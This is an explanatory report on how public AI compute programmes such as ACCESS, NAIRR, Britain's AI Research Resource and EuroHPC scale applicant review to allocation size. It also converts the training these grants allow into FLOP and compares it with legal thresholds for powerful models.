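# Matching user scrutiny to allocation size on public AI computers

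## What is public AI compute, and why would review depend on how much someone asks for?

Public AI compute is computing time for artificial intelligence that a government pays for and gives away. Training an AI model takes large numbers of graphics processors (GPUs), and few universities or small companies can afford that many. Several governments have therefore paid for big machines and invite researchers to apply for time on them. Britain has the AI Research Resource, whose machines include Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 GPUs. In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) funds ACCESS, a programme that gives out time on research computers across the country, and leads the newer National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). Some machines serve several programmes. Projects can get time on the Discoverer+ cluster in Bulgaria through the European EuroHPC programme or a national one,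 and Discoverer's *SLURM GPU billing* describes the same kind of time budget for both.

An allocation is a grant of a set amount of time on a shared machine, for a stated project and period. Public compute programmes generally require more detailed applications for larger requests. A student who wants to try out a machine fills in a short form, while a team that wants weeks on a large cluster writes a full proposal for a panel of experts. Programme managers designed this arrangement to share out scarce machines, and people have only more recently asked whether it could also help to catch dangerous AI work.

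### From a request to time on a machine

The applicant is the principal investigator, who leads the project and is responsible for its allocation. ACCESS expects principal investigators to know what their collaborators are doing and how fast the project is using its time. It also refuses anyone who applies only as a stand-in for a researcher abroad. The applicant picks a tier, which is a range of allocation sizes with the same application form and review procedure. ACCESS has four tiers. Grants on Isambard-AI range from 10,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours, according to *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* from the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS), which runs the machine. UKRI is UK Research and Innovation, the public research funder.

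A GPU-hour is one GPU reserved for one hour. A node-hour is one whole server reserved for one hour, and servers usually hold four to eight GPUs. Isambard-AI's hold four, so a project that reserves one GPU for one hour is charged a quarter of a node-hour. BriCS charges for what the system reserves, so someone who needs only ordinary processor cores on Isambard-AI is still charged for at least one GPU.

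Neither unit measures how much computation took place. People measure that in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as one addition or multiplication. The FLOP count equals the GPU-hours multiplied by the chip's peak speed and by utilisation, the share of that peak the program achieves in practice. Two teams with identical grants can therefore do quite different amounts of training.

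ACCESS adds a step by making most awards in credits, a common currency that the principal investigator then exchanges for time on a particular machine. Boerner, Deems and colleagues (2023) explain in *ACCESS* that the machine's operator sets the exchange rate. The operator may also approve, change or decline the exchange, so a second group of people looks at the project.

After that, software takes over, as BriCS's *How Isambard works* describes. A user submits a job, typically a script that lists the resources it needs. A scheduler called Slurm holds the job in a shared queue, starts it when enough GPUs are free, and releases them when the job finishes. The system charges the time to the project's budget. If the budget cannot cover the running time requested, the job does not start. No step requires a person to look at what the job computes. People make almost all their judgements earlier,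 when they review the application, though some programmes also require progress reports later.

### Four different checks

People say "review" for at least four things, and the differences matter a good deal here.

Eligibility rules sort people and projects by category. ACCESS requires project leaders to be based in the United States, be graduate students or more senior, and belong to a university, non-profit, company or similar body. They must also intend to publish the work. Since an NSF notice of July 2025, ACCESS has also barred users associated with entities on several government lists, including the export-control Entity List. These checks identify overseas project leaders, confidential commercial projects and collaborators from listed laboratories, but they give no information about what an eligible person plans to do.

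Identity verification means checking that applicants are who they say they are and belong to the organisation they name. The published rules rely mostly on email addresses for this. ACCESS rejects Gmail and Yahoo addresses, requires the address to match the stated employer, and blocks all new requests from a project if one user's address doesn't match. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* requires British applicants to give official addresses that identify each team member by name. These checks expose invented affiliations, but they are weaker than the document checks a bank runs on a new customer. Even a perfect identity check would confirm only who the applicant is and where they work.

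Merit review is expert judgement of whether a project is good science and uses the machine well. ACCESS reviewers ask whether the methods suit the question, whether the planned computations are necessary and sufficient, whether the project will use the machine efficiently, and whether the request fits the research grant behind it. The NAIRR pilot's criteria are similar. In *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026) list readiness, feasibility, the team's experience and a justified estimate of resources, and they urge applicants to show their calculations. Reviewers using these criteria will find waste, inflated requests and teams without the necessary experience. They might well notice a hazardous project if the applicants described it candidly, but the criteria do not require them to look for one. Where a funder has already reviewed the supporting grant,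 ACCESS reviewers do not reassess the project's intellectual content.

In a misuse review, reviewers would ask whether the work or the applicant could cause serious harm. Applicants would have to say what the finished model could do, who would receive it, and what would keep it from reaching anyone else. Reviewers could then catch openly hazardous projects and, probably more often, careless ones, but they would find it much harder to detect a deliberate lie. The published review criteria of ACCESS, the NAIRR pilot's research route and Britain's entry-level route contain no such question. The closest provisions are more limited. UKRI expects due diligence on research partners. According to the NAIRR Pilot instructions, the pilot's first call favoured projects on "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", but projects on other topics faced no extra question about harm.

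Of these four, only merit review grows much with the size of the request. ACCESS applies the same email and affiliation rules to projects of every size. Its eligibility rules differ slightly, in that graduate students may lead only the smaller projects. So when a programme promises closer scrutiny of large requests, it is promising to examine their science and efficiency more closely.

### Rationing

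The ACCESS policy states two aims for the allocation process. It should be a "welcoming gateway", easy for the many researchers with small needs, and it should also play an "essential curation role when demand for resources exceeds the available supply". Justification and review therefore escalate as the researcher's needs grow.

It is sensible to review larger requests more closely because a large project that turns out to be worthless makes many other people wait for nothing, while a small one hardly affects anyone else. Isambard-AI's 5,448 GPUs would yield about 47.7 million GPU-hours a year if they ran without a break. A grant of 10,000 GPU-hours is equivalent to using the entire machine for under two hours, while a grant of 1.4 million is equivalent to using it for nearly eleven days.

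Reviewers are scarce too. The ACCESS review committee consists of volunteer experts who serve terms of about three years and receive an honorarium. In its first year, the programme received 1,167 requests and approved more than 93% of them, by its own count. A panel that debated every request would spend most of its time on ones it would approve anyway. ACCESS instead asked the smallest projects for only an abstract, and a typical project went from request to first use of a machine in under two weeks.

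The finer details of these systems fit the same purpose. When the panel for the largest ACCESS requests recommends more time than exists, a formula reduces the awards, cutting large ones more than small ones. BriCS expects projects to spread their use over their lifetime, because using a year's allocation in a month would be unfair to other users. UKRI staff sort entry-level applications into three bands by quality and then, where time runs short, choose partly at random. A lottery is a good way to share scarce time among deserving projects, but nobody would use one to choose among projects that might be dangerous.

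ACCESS does have security aims. NSF wanted tighter security in July 2025, but the changes covered eligibility and identity: affiliation, email addresses and foreign ties. None of them involves the tiers or varies with the number of hours requested.

### Safety

The safety case for size-based review is that the amount of computing a person requests may be a rough warning sign, available before any training begins. Developers have generally made AI models more capable by using more computation to train them, and a more capable model may also be more useful to someone planning a cyberattack or a weapon.

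The best-developed version of this idea concerns commercial cloud companies. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) would require these companies to establish who their customers are, as banks must, when a customer's computing use passes a threshold. Frontier developers use orders of magnitude more computation than others and pay correspondingly more for it, so there are few of them, and a high threshold should affect almost nobody else.

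They acknowledge that a provider has trouble telling in advance which customers will cross the threshold, because use builds up over time. Providers also cannot see much of what their customers are doing, such as whether a job is training a new model or running a finished one, and confidentiality terms in the cloud business prevent them from seeing more.

A public programme is better placed on both counts, because applicants state the total compute they want and describe their project at the start. But smaller requests come with shorter descriptions, and applicants to the lowest ACCESS tier submit only an abstract. Adding a misuse question to the upper tiers would be simple, since they already have long forms and expert panels, but the programme would then be using a cutoff that was set to keep queues fair rather than to screen for misuse.

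The federal task force that planned NAIRR treated allocating compute and preventing harm as separate concerns. For allocation, the NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) applies the familiar principle that "as the size of the request grows larger, the bar for review increases". Its safeguards against harm don't depend on GPU-hours. It recommended the Five Safes, a framework for sensitive data under which someone approves both the project and the people on it. It also recommended annual training for every user, an ethics board to evaluate how award-holders use the resource, and stricter entry conditions for datasets and other resources likely to be put to sensitive uses.

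The NAIRR Task Force was concerned mainly with privacy and civil rights rather than dangerous models, although it did want at least one machine capable of training models with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, recommended in its *Submission to the Request for Information (RFI) on Implementing Initial Findings* that the task force let researchers study large existing models through infrastructure that guards against misuse. This approach controls access to the models rather than the amount of computing.

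### NAIRR, from pilot to operations center

NAIRR is the programme where these choices are most open. Congress ordered a plan for it in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The task force began work in June 2021, and its final report in January 2023 put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. NSF launched a more modest pilot in January 2024 with 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners, who contributed computing, data and models in kind. In September 2025, after the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* had recommended a permanent operation, NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) invited bids to run one. The San Diego Supercomputer Center won, working with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) announced the award of $35 million over five years on 1 September 2026. The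 new center will build on the pilot, which had by then served about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states. The award averages $7 million a year, compared with the $55–65 million a year the task force proposed for running the system, though the new center has a narrower job and buys no research hardware.

NSF gives the center twelve months to submit a plan for handling allocations and twenty-four to complete any handover from the pilot's teams. The center must also set "appropriate security requirements" for users, which NSF leaves it to define. Within about a year, then, the San Diego center has to decide whether the size of a request should affect anything besides how computing time is rationed.

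### What changes when the purpose changes

When the goal is to ration computer time, mistakes on small grants matter little because they waste little of it. The same reasoning applies to safety only if smaller grants also allow less harm, which may not be true. Applicants competing for scarce time have a reason to exaggerate their needs, and merit reviewers have long practice in checking whether teams need as much as they request. But an applicant worried about a misuse review has a reason to ask for less, and the present system gives modest requests a quick decision.

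A programme that wanted its tiers to do both jobs would need to know how much training each tier allows, and how that compares with the amounts legislators have treated as risky. It would need evidence on whether dangerous projects are large. It would have to decide when several requests count as one, and whether to keep a running total across renewals and programmes. It would also have to find people able to judge misuse, since the programmes recruited the computational science specialists on their present panels to judge something else.

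## How do current programmes match review to the size of a request?

The San Diego center can draw on existing programmes when it sets its tiers. The NAIRR pilot already has several application routes, and four other public programmes have their own: ACCESS, Britain's AI Research Resource, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU, the EU body that runs Europe's shared supercomputers) and INCITE, through which the US Department of Energy allocates time on its largest machines. All five require more from applicants who request larger allocations. However, their size thresholds differ widely, and a request that one programme decides in four working days can take two months at another.

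### ACCESS and NAIRR

ACCESS caps its three lower tiers at 400,000 credits for an Explore project, 1,500,000 for Discover and 3,000,000 for Accelerate. Anyone who needs more applies to Maximize, which has no cap of its own, although the sites that run the machines may set one. The paperwork grows from an abstract for Explore to one page for Discover, three for Accelerate and ten for Maximize. ACCESS's allocation policy asks Accelerate applicants for three to five pages, but its *Project Types* page gives three as the maximum. *Leveraging National Supercomputing Resources for Research and Education* (Deems, 2026) also gives three, which is probably right because Deems used to lead ACCESS allocations.

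The most important change in review comes between Discover and Accelerate. For requests of up to 1.5 million credits, staff do little more than confirm that the applicant is eligible and that the machine suits the work. Above that, members of the volunteer review committee judge the proposal's merit. For Maximize proposals, ACCESS assigns reviewers who know the field, looking outside the committee if nobody on it does, and then puts each proposal before a meeting of the whole panel. It aims to review these proposals as rigorously as NSF reviews comparable grant proposals.

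ACCESS takes requests for the lower three tiers at any time and typically decides within two weeks, though Deems reports a median of 0.65 days from request to decision in 2024, and an approval rate of 91%. Researchers can apply for Maximize allocations twice a year, and ACCESS suggests that they start with a smaller project while they wait.

Credits are hard to picture because each machine has its own exchange rate. Illinois Computes, a University of Illinois programme, sends its researchers to Explore or Discover if they want less than 11,250 hours on DeltaAI, a cluster of Nvidia H100 GPUs. Discover's upper limit is therefore very roughly 11,000 hours on a modern chip. ACCESS enforces its limits strictly, on the grounds that applying is easy, and encourages researchers to make their work efficient enough to fit within a tier. Many requests therefore probably fall just under a limit for innocent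 reasons.

The NAIRR pilot sorts requests by the kind of project more than by the amount requested. The lowest tier is sandboxes, which are isolated environments for anyone who wants to experiment. The funding website Granted repeats the pilot's notice that these are open. Start-up projects are the next tier and get a small, capped allocation on one machine for up to three months. Applicants fill in an online form, may add a page, and hear back within two weeks.

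Full research requests need a project description of up to three pages, however much computing the team wants, and NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets no upper limit on the amount. At least two reviewers read each proposal, with the number depending on the size and complexity of the request. A committee with a member from every organisation that supplies computing then matches the successful projects to machines, and may change how much computing they get. Deems puts the whole process at six to eight weeks, while Dahan and colleagues allow up to three months.

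In deep partnerships, the pilot's most unusual route, a company works alongside the researchers it selects and sets its own deadlines, durations and expectations. Red Hat Research's *Submissions open for IBM-AI Alliance National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot Projects* (2025) describes one such call, which accepted proposals for about six weeks in two tracks, core AI and AI in science. Engineers who work with a team for months will presumably learn more about its project than a reviewer could from three pages, though nobody seems to have designed the route for that purpose.

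### EuroHPC, Britain and the Department of Energy

EuroHPC JU has the clearest size limit of the five. It offers companies three modes of access to its AI machines. Playground is for newcomers with small needs, who submit a brief application and pass an eligibility and technical check. This takes at most two working days, and applicants do not compete with each other, according to EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025). Fast Lane gives companies experienced with supercomputers up to 50,000 GPU-hours for at most three months, and EuroHPC JU promises approval within four working days in *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*. *AI Factories Access Calls* directs companies that need more to Large Scale, where projects can last a year. Large Scale is the only mode in which a panel of experts chooses among the applicants, according to the *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025). The panel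 reviews applications after two cut-off dates a month.

Applicants who already have certain EU funding can skip this review. Applications from winners of the EIC Accelerator, an EU funding scheme for start-ups, go through "without further evaluation" and get priority. EU-funded research projects get the same treatment in the AI for Science mode. A large request from a funded team can therefore face less review than a modest one from an unfunded team. This makes sense when the review is meant to decide whether the work deserves support, because the earlier funder has already decided that, but it would make much less sense in a misuse review unless the earlier funder had also checked for misuse.

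Scientists apply through separate access modes. Benchmark and Development access, for testing and writing code, takes two or three weeks to obtain. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) offers six-month allocations after a technical review and a peer review, with access within a month of the deadline. A later overview, EuroHPC JU's *High-Performance Computing* (2026), lists twelve months, but IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing centre, lists six, as the call does. Applicants for Regular access wait up to four months, and those for Extreme Scale access wait up to six.

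The scoring rules for an earlier version of the AI mode give an idea of how demanding peer review is. Reviewers scored each proposal out of five on three criteria. EuroHPC JU (2024) required at least three on each and ten in total, so a proposal that scored three on every criterion failed by one point. Proposals that passed received computing time in order of arrival until it ran out, so a higher score gave them no priority.

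Britain's entry route, Gateway, offers 10,000 GPU-hours for use within three months. One member of the delivery team gives each application what UKRI calls a "light touch" review, and successful applicants can expect access about a month after they apply. Companies face more paperwork than that label suggests, because subsidy law requires them to list their project's costs and keep the value of the free computing below a set share of those costs. The limit ranges from 25% for a large firm developing a product to 70% for a small one doing early research. A start-up may well find this accounting harder than describing its AI. Larger requests go through Rapid Access, which offers up to 20,000 GPU-hours, or the 2026 open access call, which covers projects from 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours.

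INCITE awards usually run from 500,000 to 2 million node-hours. Each node is a server with four to eight GPUs, so even the lower figure is at least two million GPU-hours, more than the largest British award. INCITE holds one call a year and uses expert panels to review proposals, while the Department of Energy's computing centres give out smaller amounts at their own discretion.

The table puts the tiers side by side, with a dash for a missing detail.

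| Programme and tier | Size limit | Documents | Who reviews | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCESS Explore | 400,000 credits | Abstract | Staff at the computing sites | Usually about a day |
| ACCESS Discover | 1,500,000 credits | 1 page | Staff at the computing sites | Usually about a day |
| ACCESS Accelerate | 3,000,000 credits | 3 pages | Committee members and site staff | Typically within 2 weeks |
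| ACCESS Maximize | None | 10 pages | Full panel and site staff | Two rounds a year |
| NAIRR sandbox | — | — | — | — |
| NAIRR start-up | Small, capped; one machine | Form, optional page | — | Within 2 weeks |
| NAIRR research | None | Up to 3 pages | Two or more peer reviewers, then a matching committee | 6–8 weeks, at most 3 months |
| NAIRR deep partnership | Varies by partner | Similar to research | Varies by partner | Varies by partner |
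| EuroHPC Playground | Small | Brief application | Eligibility and technical check | 2 working days |
| EuroHPC Fast Lane | 50,000 GPU-hours | — | No expert panel; first come, first served | 4 working days |
| EuroHPC Large Scale | Above 50,000 GPU-hours | — | Expert panel | Panel works after two cut-offs a month |
| EuroHPC Benchmark and Development | Fixed amounts | — | — | 2–3 weeks |
| EuroHPC AI for Science | Fixed amounts | Proposal | Technical and peer review | 1 month |
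| EuroHPC Regular | Large projects | Proposal | Peer review | 4 months |
| EuroHPC Extreme Scale | Extremely large projects | Proposal | Peer review | 6 months |
| UK Gateway | 10,000 GPU-hours | Form and two templates | One member of the delivery team | About 1 month, including access |
| UK Rapid Access | 20,000 GPU-hours | — | — | — |
| UK open access call, 2026 | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours | — | — | — |
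| INCITE | Usually 500,000 to 2 million node-hours | Full proposal | Expert panels | One call a year |
| Department of Energy discretionary | Smaller | Short proposal | Staff at the computing centres | Year-round |

### One request, four answers

Suppose a team wants 50,000 GPU-hours. A European start-up can get them within the week, without a panel reviewing its plan. An American university group applying to NAIRR will write three pages, face at least two reviewers and wait at least a month and a half. If the same group asks ACCESS for H100s, it will probably need a Maximize allocation. On the Illinois figure, Discover's limit is about 22,500 hours and Accelerate's is twice that, so the group would have to write ten pages and wait for the next half-yearly round. In Britain, 50,000 GPU-hours is the minimum for the open access call and five times the Gateway maximum.

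These differences seem to reflect how much computing time each programme has to give and whom it wants to attract. EuroHPC JU, for example, built its fast modes to get start-ups onto its machines with as little administration as possible. Thresholds based on danger would probably be more alike, since 50,000 hours allows much the same training wherever the machine is.

Canada has a rare example of a programme that changed its threshold for full review and explained why. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) runs an annual competition for large allocations and a quicker service for small ones. In 2024 it raised the minimum for the competition to 200 core-years of ordinary processing or 25 RGU-years of GPU time (an RGU is a unit that adjusts for how powerful a GPU is), mainly to reduce the number of applications. Applications fell from 707 to 670, then rose to 702 the next year. Some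 projects that would have faced the full competition in 2023 could use only the quicker service in 2024.

Much of the six-month wait for a Maximize decision is the gap between meetings rather than time spent on scrutiny. Programmes can review requests quickly when they choose to. EuroHPC JU completes peer review in one month for AI for Science, compared with four months for Regular access.

### What the larger applicants have to prove

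The ACCESS merit criteria stay the same at every size, and larger applicants have to supply more evidence on each.

In *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, Michael and Middelkoop (2025) criticise a request for 18,000 node-hours on servers with four GPUs each, or 72,000 GPU-hours. The applicants cite earlier experiments that took one or two thousand GPU-hours, but do not connect those figures to the total. Michael and Middelkoop compare the reviewer's job to grading a maths problem, in which every step has to make sense.

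Their example of an excellent request is for 50,000 GPU-hours, plus 25,000 hours on another type of AI chip. The applicants had found that one training run took about 500 hours on an A100 GPU. They list four tasks and estimate how many runs each one needs, for a total of 200. The first task, which accounts for 10,000 of the GPU-hours, is a foundation model, a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many uses. A reviewer can check all of this in a few minutes without considering what the foundation model might be able to do.

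Programmes also consider a team's readiness, which may incidentally improve safety. The NAIRR pilot's advisers list failure to show experience at a similar scale as a common pitfall. An unknown group will therefore struggle to get a very large allocation on its first attempt, whatever its intentions. But this screens out only inexperienced teams. A capable team with a good record would do well on all of these criteria, and would also be the most able to build something dangerous.

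### Who the applicant is

Identity checks barely change with the size of the request. ACCESS applies its email and restricted-list rules at every tier and makes the principal investigator responsible for ensuring that each person who joins the project meets them.

The other programmes are similar. The NAIRR pilot accepts only institutional email addresses, which Michael and Middelkoop present as a general requirement. It asks about citizenship only when a particular machine requires it, as at some federal facilities, regardless of how many hours the user requests. EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* bases eligibility mainly on the country where an organisation is established. Britain's email rule applies even to Gateway.

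Larger applications reveal more about the people involved, although nobody checks their identities more closely. Full NAIRR proposals name every team member, including students, with affiliations and roles. ACCESS Maximize applicants must report all the funding behind the proposed work. ACCESS asks for this to judge whether the team has enough money and staff to finish, but it would also be useful to anyone worried about misuse, because it shows who is paying. Even on a small project, ACCESS normally requires graduate students to include their adviser.

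The smallest projects are also partly public, because ACCESS publishes the title, abstract, principal investigator and institution of every approved project. An Explore applicant writes little beyond an abstract, so anyone can read most of what the staff reviewed.

### Questions close to misuse

A few programmes do ask about the content of a project in ways that touch on harm.

NAIRR comes closest to matching review to the size of a request. Its three-page research proposals must mention, under support needs, any export-controlled code, arms-regulation restrictions, proprietary data or personal health information. This requirement loosely follows size, because start-up applicants don't have to write a proposal. Its purpose is practical, since some data can only go on certain machines, but an honest answer might also alert a reviewer to sensitive work. Many hazardous projects would have nothing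 to declare, however, because a team can train a harmful model on public data with ordinary open-source code.

ACCESS gives company projects an extra screening, whatever their size, to make sure that the work will be open. The NAIRR pilot also requires its users to make their research products openly available. Openness helps safety by discouraging secret projects and letting other scientists notice problems. But if the product is a model that could help someone build a weapon, requiring its release increases the risk of misuse.

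European programmes emphasise ethics more than the others do. EuroHPC JU's AI for Science mode has a declared focus on "ethical Artificial Intelligence", although reviewers score proposals on excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation. When the EU revised EuroHPC's rules in 2024, the European Parliament wanted to go further and admit only proposals for trustworthy and ethical AI, whatever the size of the request. Individual sites also have rules. Discoverer, the Bulgarian centre, has an acceptable-use policy for all users that covers lawful and ethical use and restricts commercial work to civilian purposes. Such rules are useful because they give a site grounds to act against users it catches breaking them, but they don't help it detect misuse.

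In Britain, Gateway assessors ask what a project will produce, who will benefit, and how it supports government priorities, which include defence. A question about who might be harmed would be easy to add, but one member of staff would have to judge the answer in a review that UKRI designed to be light.

### Allocation by affiliation

The EU Node of the European Open Science Cloud, an EU effort to connect research data and services, offers researchers online notebooks, virtual machines and storage. The European Commission's *EOSC EU Node User Access Policy* sets the rules for how much each person gets, which do not involve reviewing a project.

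Users log in with their university account, and the university passes on a label such as "faculty", "staff" or "student". This label determines their allowance, and they don't have to explain what they will use the credits for. Students can look around but get no credits. Staff and other employees get 1,000 credits every 90 days, but no GPUs. Faculty get 2,000 credits and may use GPUs if their institution is in the EU or in a country associated with the EU's research programme.

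This is a better identity check than an email rule because a student and a professor may have addresses at the same domain, but the university's records show each person's role. The check depends on the quality of those records, and the Commission expects some universities to send incomplete information. It tells affected users to raise the problem with their home institution first.

The allowances are small. A virtual machine with a GPU uses 400 credits a day, so a professor's whole allowance lasts five days, or 120 GPU-hours. A Gateway project gets more than eighty times that. Professors can also create groups, each with its own 6,000 credits, or 360 GPU-hours. They can invite colleagues who have no credits themselves, and who can use the group's services but can't start new ones. The programme relies on the status of the person who set up the group, much as ACCESS relies on its principal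 investigators.

On the EU Node, a staff member who spends at least 70% of the allowance in two consecutive periods, and never leaves resources idle long enough to lose them, can move up to the faculty level and gain access to GPUs. The website offers the upgrade automatically, and it takes effect immediately, without review. ACCESS, by contrast, asks users for a progress report before it releases the second half of their credits. The EU Node's rule would look strange in a system built for safety, but it seems reasonable enough with 120 GPU-hours at stake, and it saves the programme's staff from reading a great many requests.

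The Commission reviews requests for larger amounts. EU-funded projects can receive up to 40,000 extra credits, equal to 2,400 GPU-hours, which is about a quarter of what Britain gives to beginners. The project coordinator must submit the grant number, the name of the Commission official in charge and a short description of the intended use. Staff evaluate this information before releasing any credits.

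## How much AI training does a grant buy, and how near is that to legal thresholds?

Programmes measure their grants in GPU-hours, node-hours or credits, while laws on powerful AI models set their thresholds in FLOP. On an H100-class chip, grants with quick approval provide fewer FLOP than any current legal threshold, and Britain's largest grants fall between the EU's two thresholds. The biggest awards on American government supercomputers come close to the upper EU threshold and might pass it. No ordinary grant comes near the threshold that California and New York use.

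### From hours to operations

The conversion is:

FLOP = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × utilisation

The 3,600 converts hours to seconds. Peak speed is the chip's theoretical maximum, and utilisation is the share of that speed the training run achieves. The European Commission (2025) gives the same formula in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, but with the number of chips multiplied by the seconds they run in place of GPU-hours multiplied by 3,600.

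The GH200, the Nvidia chip in Isambard-AI, peaks at about 990 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in AI training. At 40% utilisation it does 396 trillion useful operations a second, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ an hour. The 10,000 GPU-hours of Britain's Gateway route therefore provide about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP. The 50,000 hours of EuroHPC's Fast Lane provide 7 × 10²², and the 1.4 million hours at the top of Britain's open access call provide 2 × 10²⁴.

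The guidelines also describe a method that ignores the hardware and works from the model:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or a piece of one), two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. At that rate, a Gateway grant could train a model with 1 billion parameters on about 2.4 trillion tokens. The Fast Lane limit would be enough to train 7 billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens, and the top British grant 70 billion parameters on nearly 5 trillion tokens.

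Reviewers can check the two methods against each other. If applicants state the size of their model and the amount of data, the second method gives the FLOP they need, and the first converts that into hours. An applicant who requested five times that many hours would need to explain why.

### What can throw the estimate off

The largest error comes from treating all GPUs alike. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) lists 16-bit peaks of 312 trillion operations a second for the A100 and 989 trillion for its successor, the H100. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 GPU-hours on A100s provide 4.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a third of what they provide on GH200s. The newer GB200 has a peak of 2,500 trillion. At the same utilisation, 10,000 GPU-hours on GB200s would provide 3.6 × 10²² FLOP, eight times the A100 figure.

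Britain's Gateway limit is the same for two kinds of chip. It covers time on Isambard-AI and on Dawn, a Cambridge machine with 1,024 Intel Max 1550 GPUs, according to the government guidance *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, updated in June 2026. Intel rates the Max 1550 at a little over 800 trillion operations a second, so the two chips differ little in rated speed. Some programmes adjust for speed, as Canada does with its RGU. ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator* explains that a GPU-hour uses more credits than an hour on an ordinary processor core because it delivers more computing.

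The number format also affects how much training a grant allows. Chips work faster when they store each number in fewer bits, though the results are less precise. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second in 8-bit format, twice its 16-bit speed. The European Commission counts operations equally in any format, so a team that moves from 16 bits to 8 can get up to twice as many countable FLOP from the same grant. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark assumed 8-bit training and calculated that 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 35 million H100-hours. With 16-bit numbers, it would take about 70 million.

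Manufacturers' data sheets can overstate the speed available for training. The fastest speed Nvidia quotes for the H100, 3,958 trillion operations a second, assumes 8-bit numbers and sparsity, in which the chip skips calculations involving zeros. Training generally can't use sparsity, so the figure has to be halved. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) makes the same correction for the GB200. Nvidia advertises 360 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second for a cabinet of 72 chips, which is 5,000 trillion each with sparsity and 2,500 trillion without. An official who put the H100's 3,958 trillion into the formula for a 16-bit run would overestimate its training fourfold, because sparsity doubles the figure and 8-bit numbers double it again.

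Utilisation is harder to estimate, because it depends on the team's software and on how long the chips wait for data from memory, storage and each other. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38–43% for Llama 3.1, a large model that Meta trained on H100s. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of removing dangerous material from training data, reports 56%. It also cites an estimate that an H100 can reach only about 80% of its official peak even when it is only multiplying matrices, so 56% is very good.

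*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% utilisation for steady training on Nvidia's B300 chips. Restarts lowered the average to 18%, and utilisation was only 13.7% in a later stage with longer texts. The B300 has more than twice the peak speed of an H100, but at 18% utilisation it does about 405 trillion useful operations a second, nearly the same as an H100 at 40%. Faster chips increase the maximum amount of training a grant can buy, but a team may need some time to get near that maximum.

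Failures also reduce how much training a grant buys. A training run saves its progress at intervals, and if it crashes, everything since the last save is lost. In *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), Coles, Schuppli and colleagues describe helping to train Apertus, an open Swiss language model, on up to 4,096 GPUs of Alps, the Swiss public supercomputer. A bug in the operating system kept crashing servers during long jobs, and a fault in an Nvidia software library made large jobs almost certain to fail at the start. Other users' work slowed the shared storage. Even after the engineers had fixed these problems, training on 4,096 GPUs was about 20% less efficient than a smaller run.

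Clark suggests multiplying the hours by 1.5 to allow for bugs and failed runs. By that rule, a team that wants 7 × 10²² FLOP in its finished model should request about 75,000 GPU-hours instead of 50,000. Teams also spend hours on trial runs and tests that don't contribute to the final model. The formula therefore estimates how much compute a grant could put into one model if nearly everything went well.

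### How well does it match real runs?

Four published training runs allow a check, three of them on public machines.

Researchers trained BLOOM, an open multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, on the French public supercomputer Jean Zay. *BLOOM* (2022) gives the total as 1,082,990 GPU-hours, over about three and a half months on 384 A100s. That total probably includes the 32 GPUs in the team's four spare servers, because it is close to what all 416 GPUs would use in that time. The model trained on about 366 billion tokens, which comes to 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP by the second formula.

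The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak speed. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, including 2.664 million for the main training run and 5,000 for the final stage that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. This total excludes earlier research and trial runs. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) independently estimates the training at 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. Putting all 671 billion into the second formula would give 6 × 10²⁵, about eighteen times the result for the parameters in use.

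The technical report *Apertus* (2025) gives 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 6 million GPU-hours for the largest Apertus model, which has 70 billion parameters. Neither figure includes failures or downtime. Coles and colleagues measured about 723 tokens a second on each GPU. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens take 5.8 million GPU-hours, which is close to the report's figure.

The fourth run trained Lucie 7B, a smaller open model, also on Jean Zay. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports 574,564 H100-hours and about 2.3 trillion tokens.

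| Model | GPU-hours | FLOP from the hours, at 40% utilisation | FLOP by another method | Utilisation this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 1.08 million (A100) | 4.9 × 10²³ | 3.9 × 10²³ | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.79 million (H800) | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | 29% |
| Apertus 70B | 6 million (GH200) | 8.6 × 10²⁴ | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 32% |
| Lucie 7B | 0.57 million (H100) | 8.2 × 10²³ | 1.0 × 10²³ | 5% |

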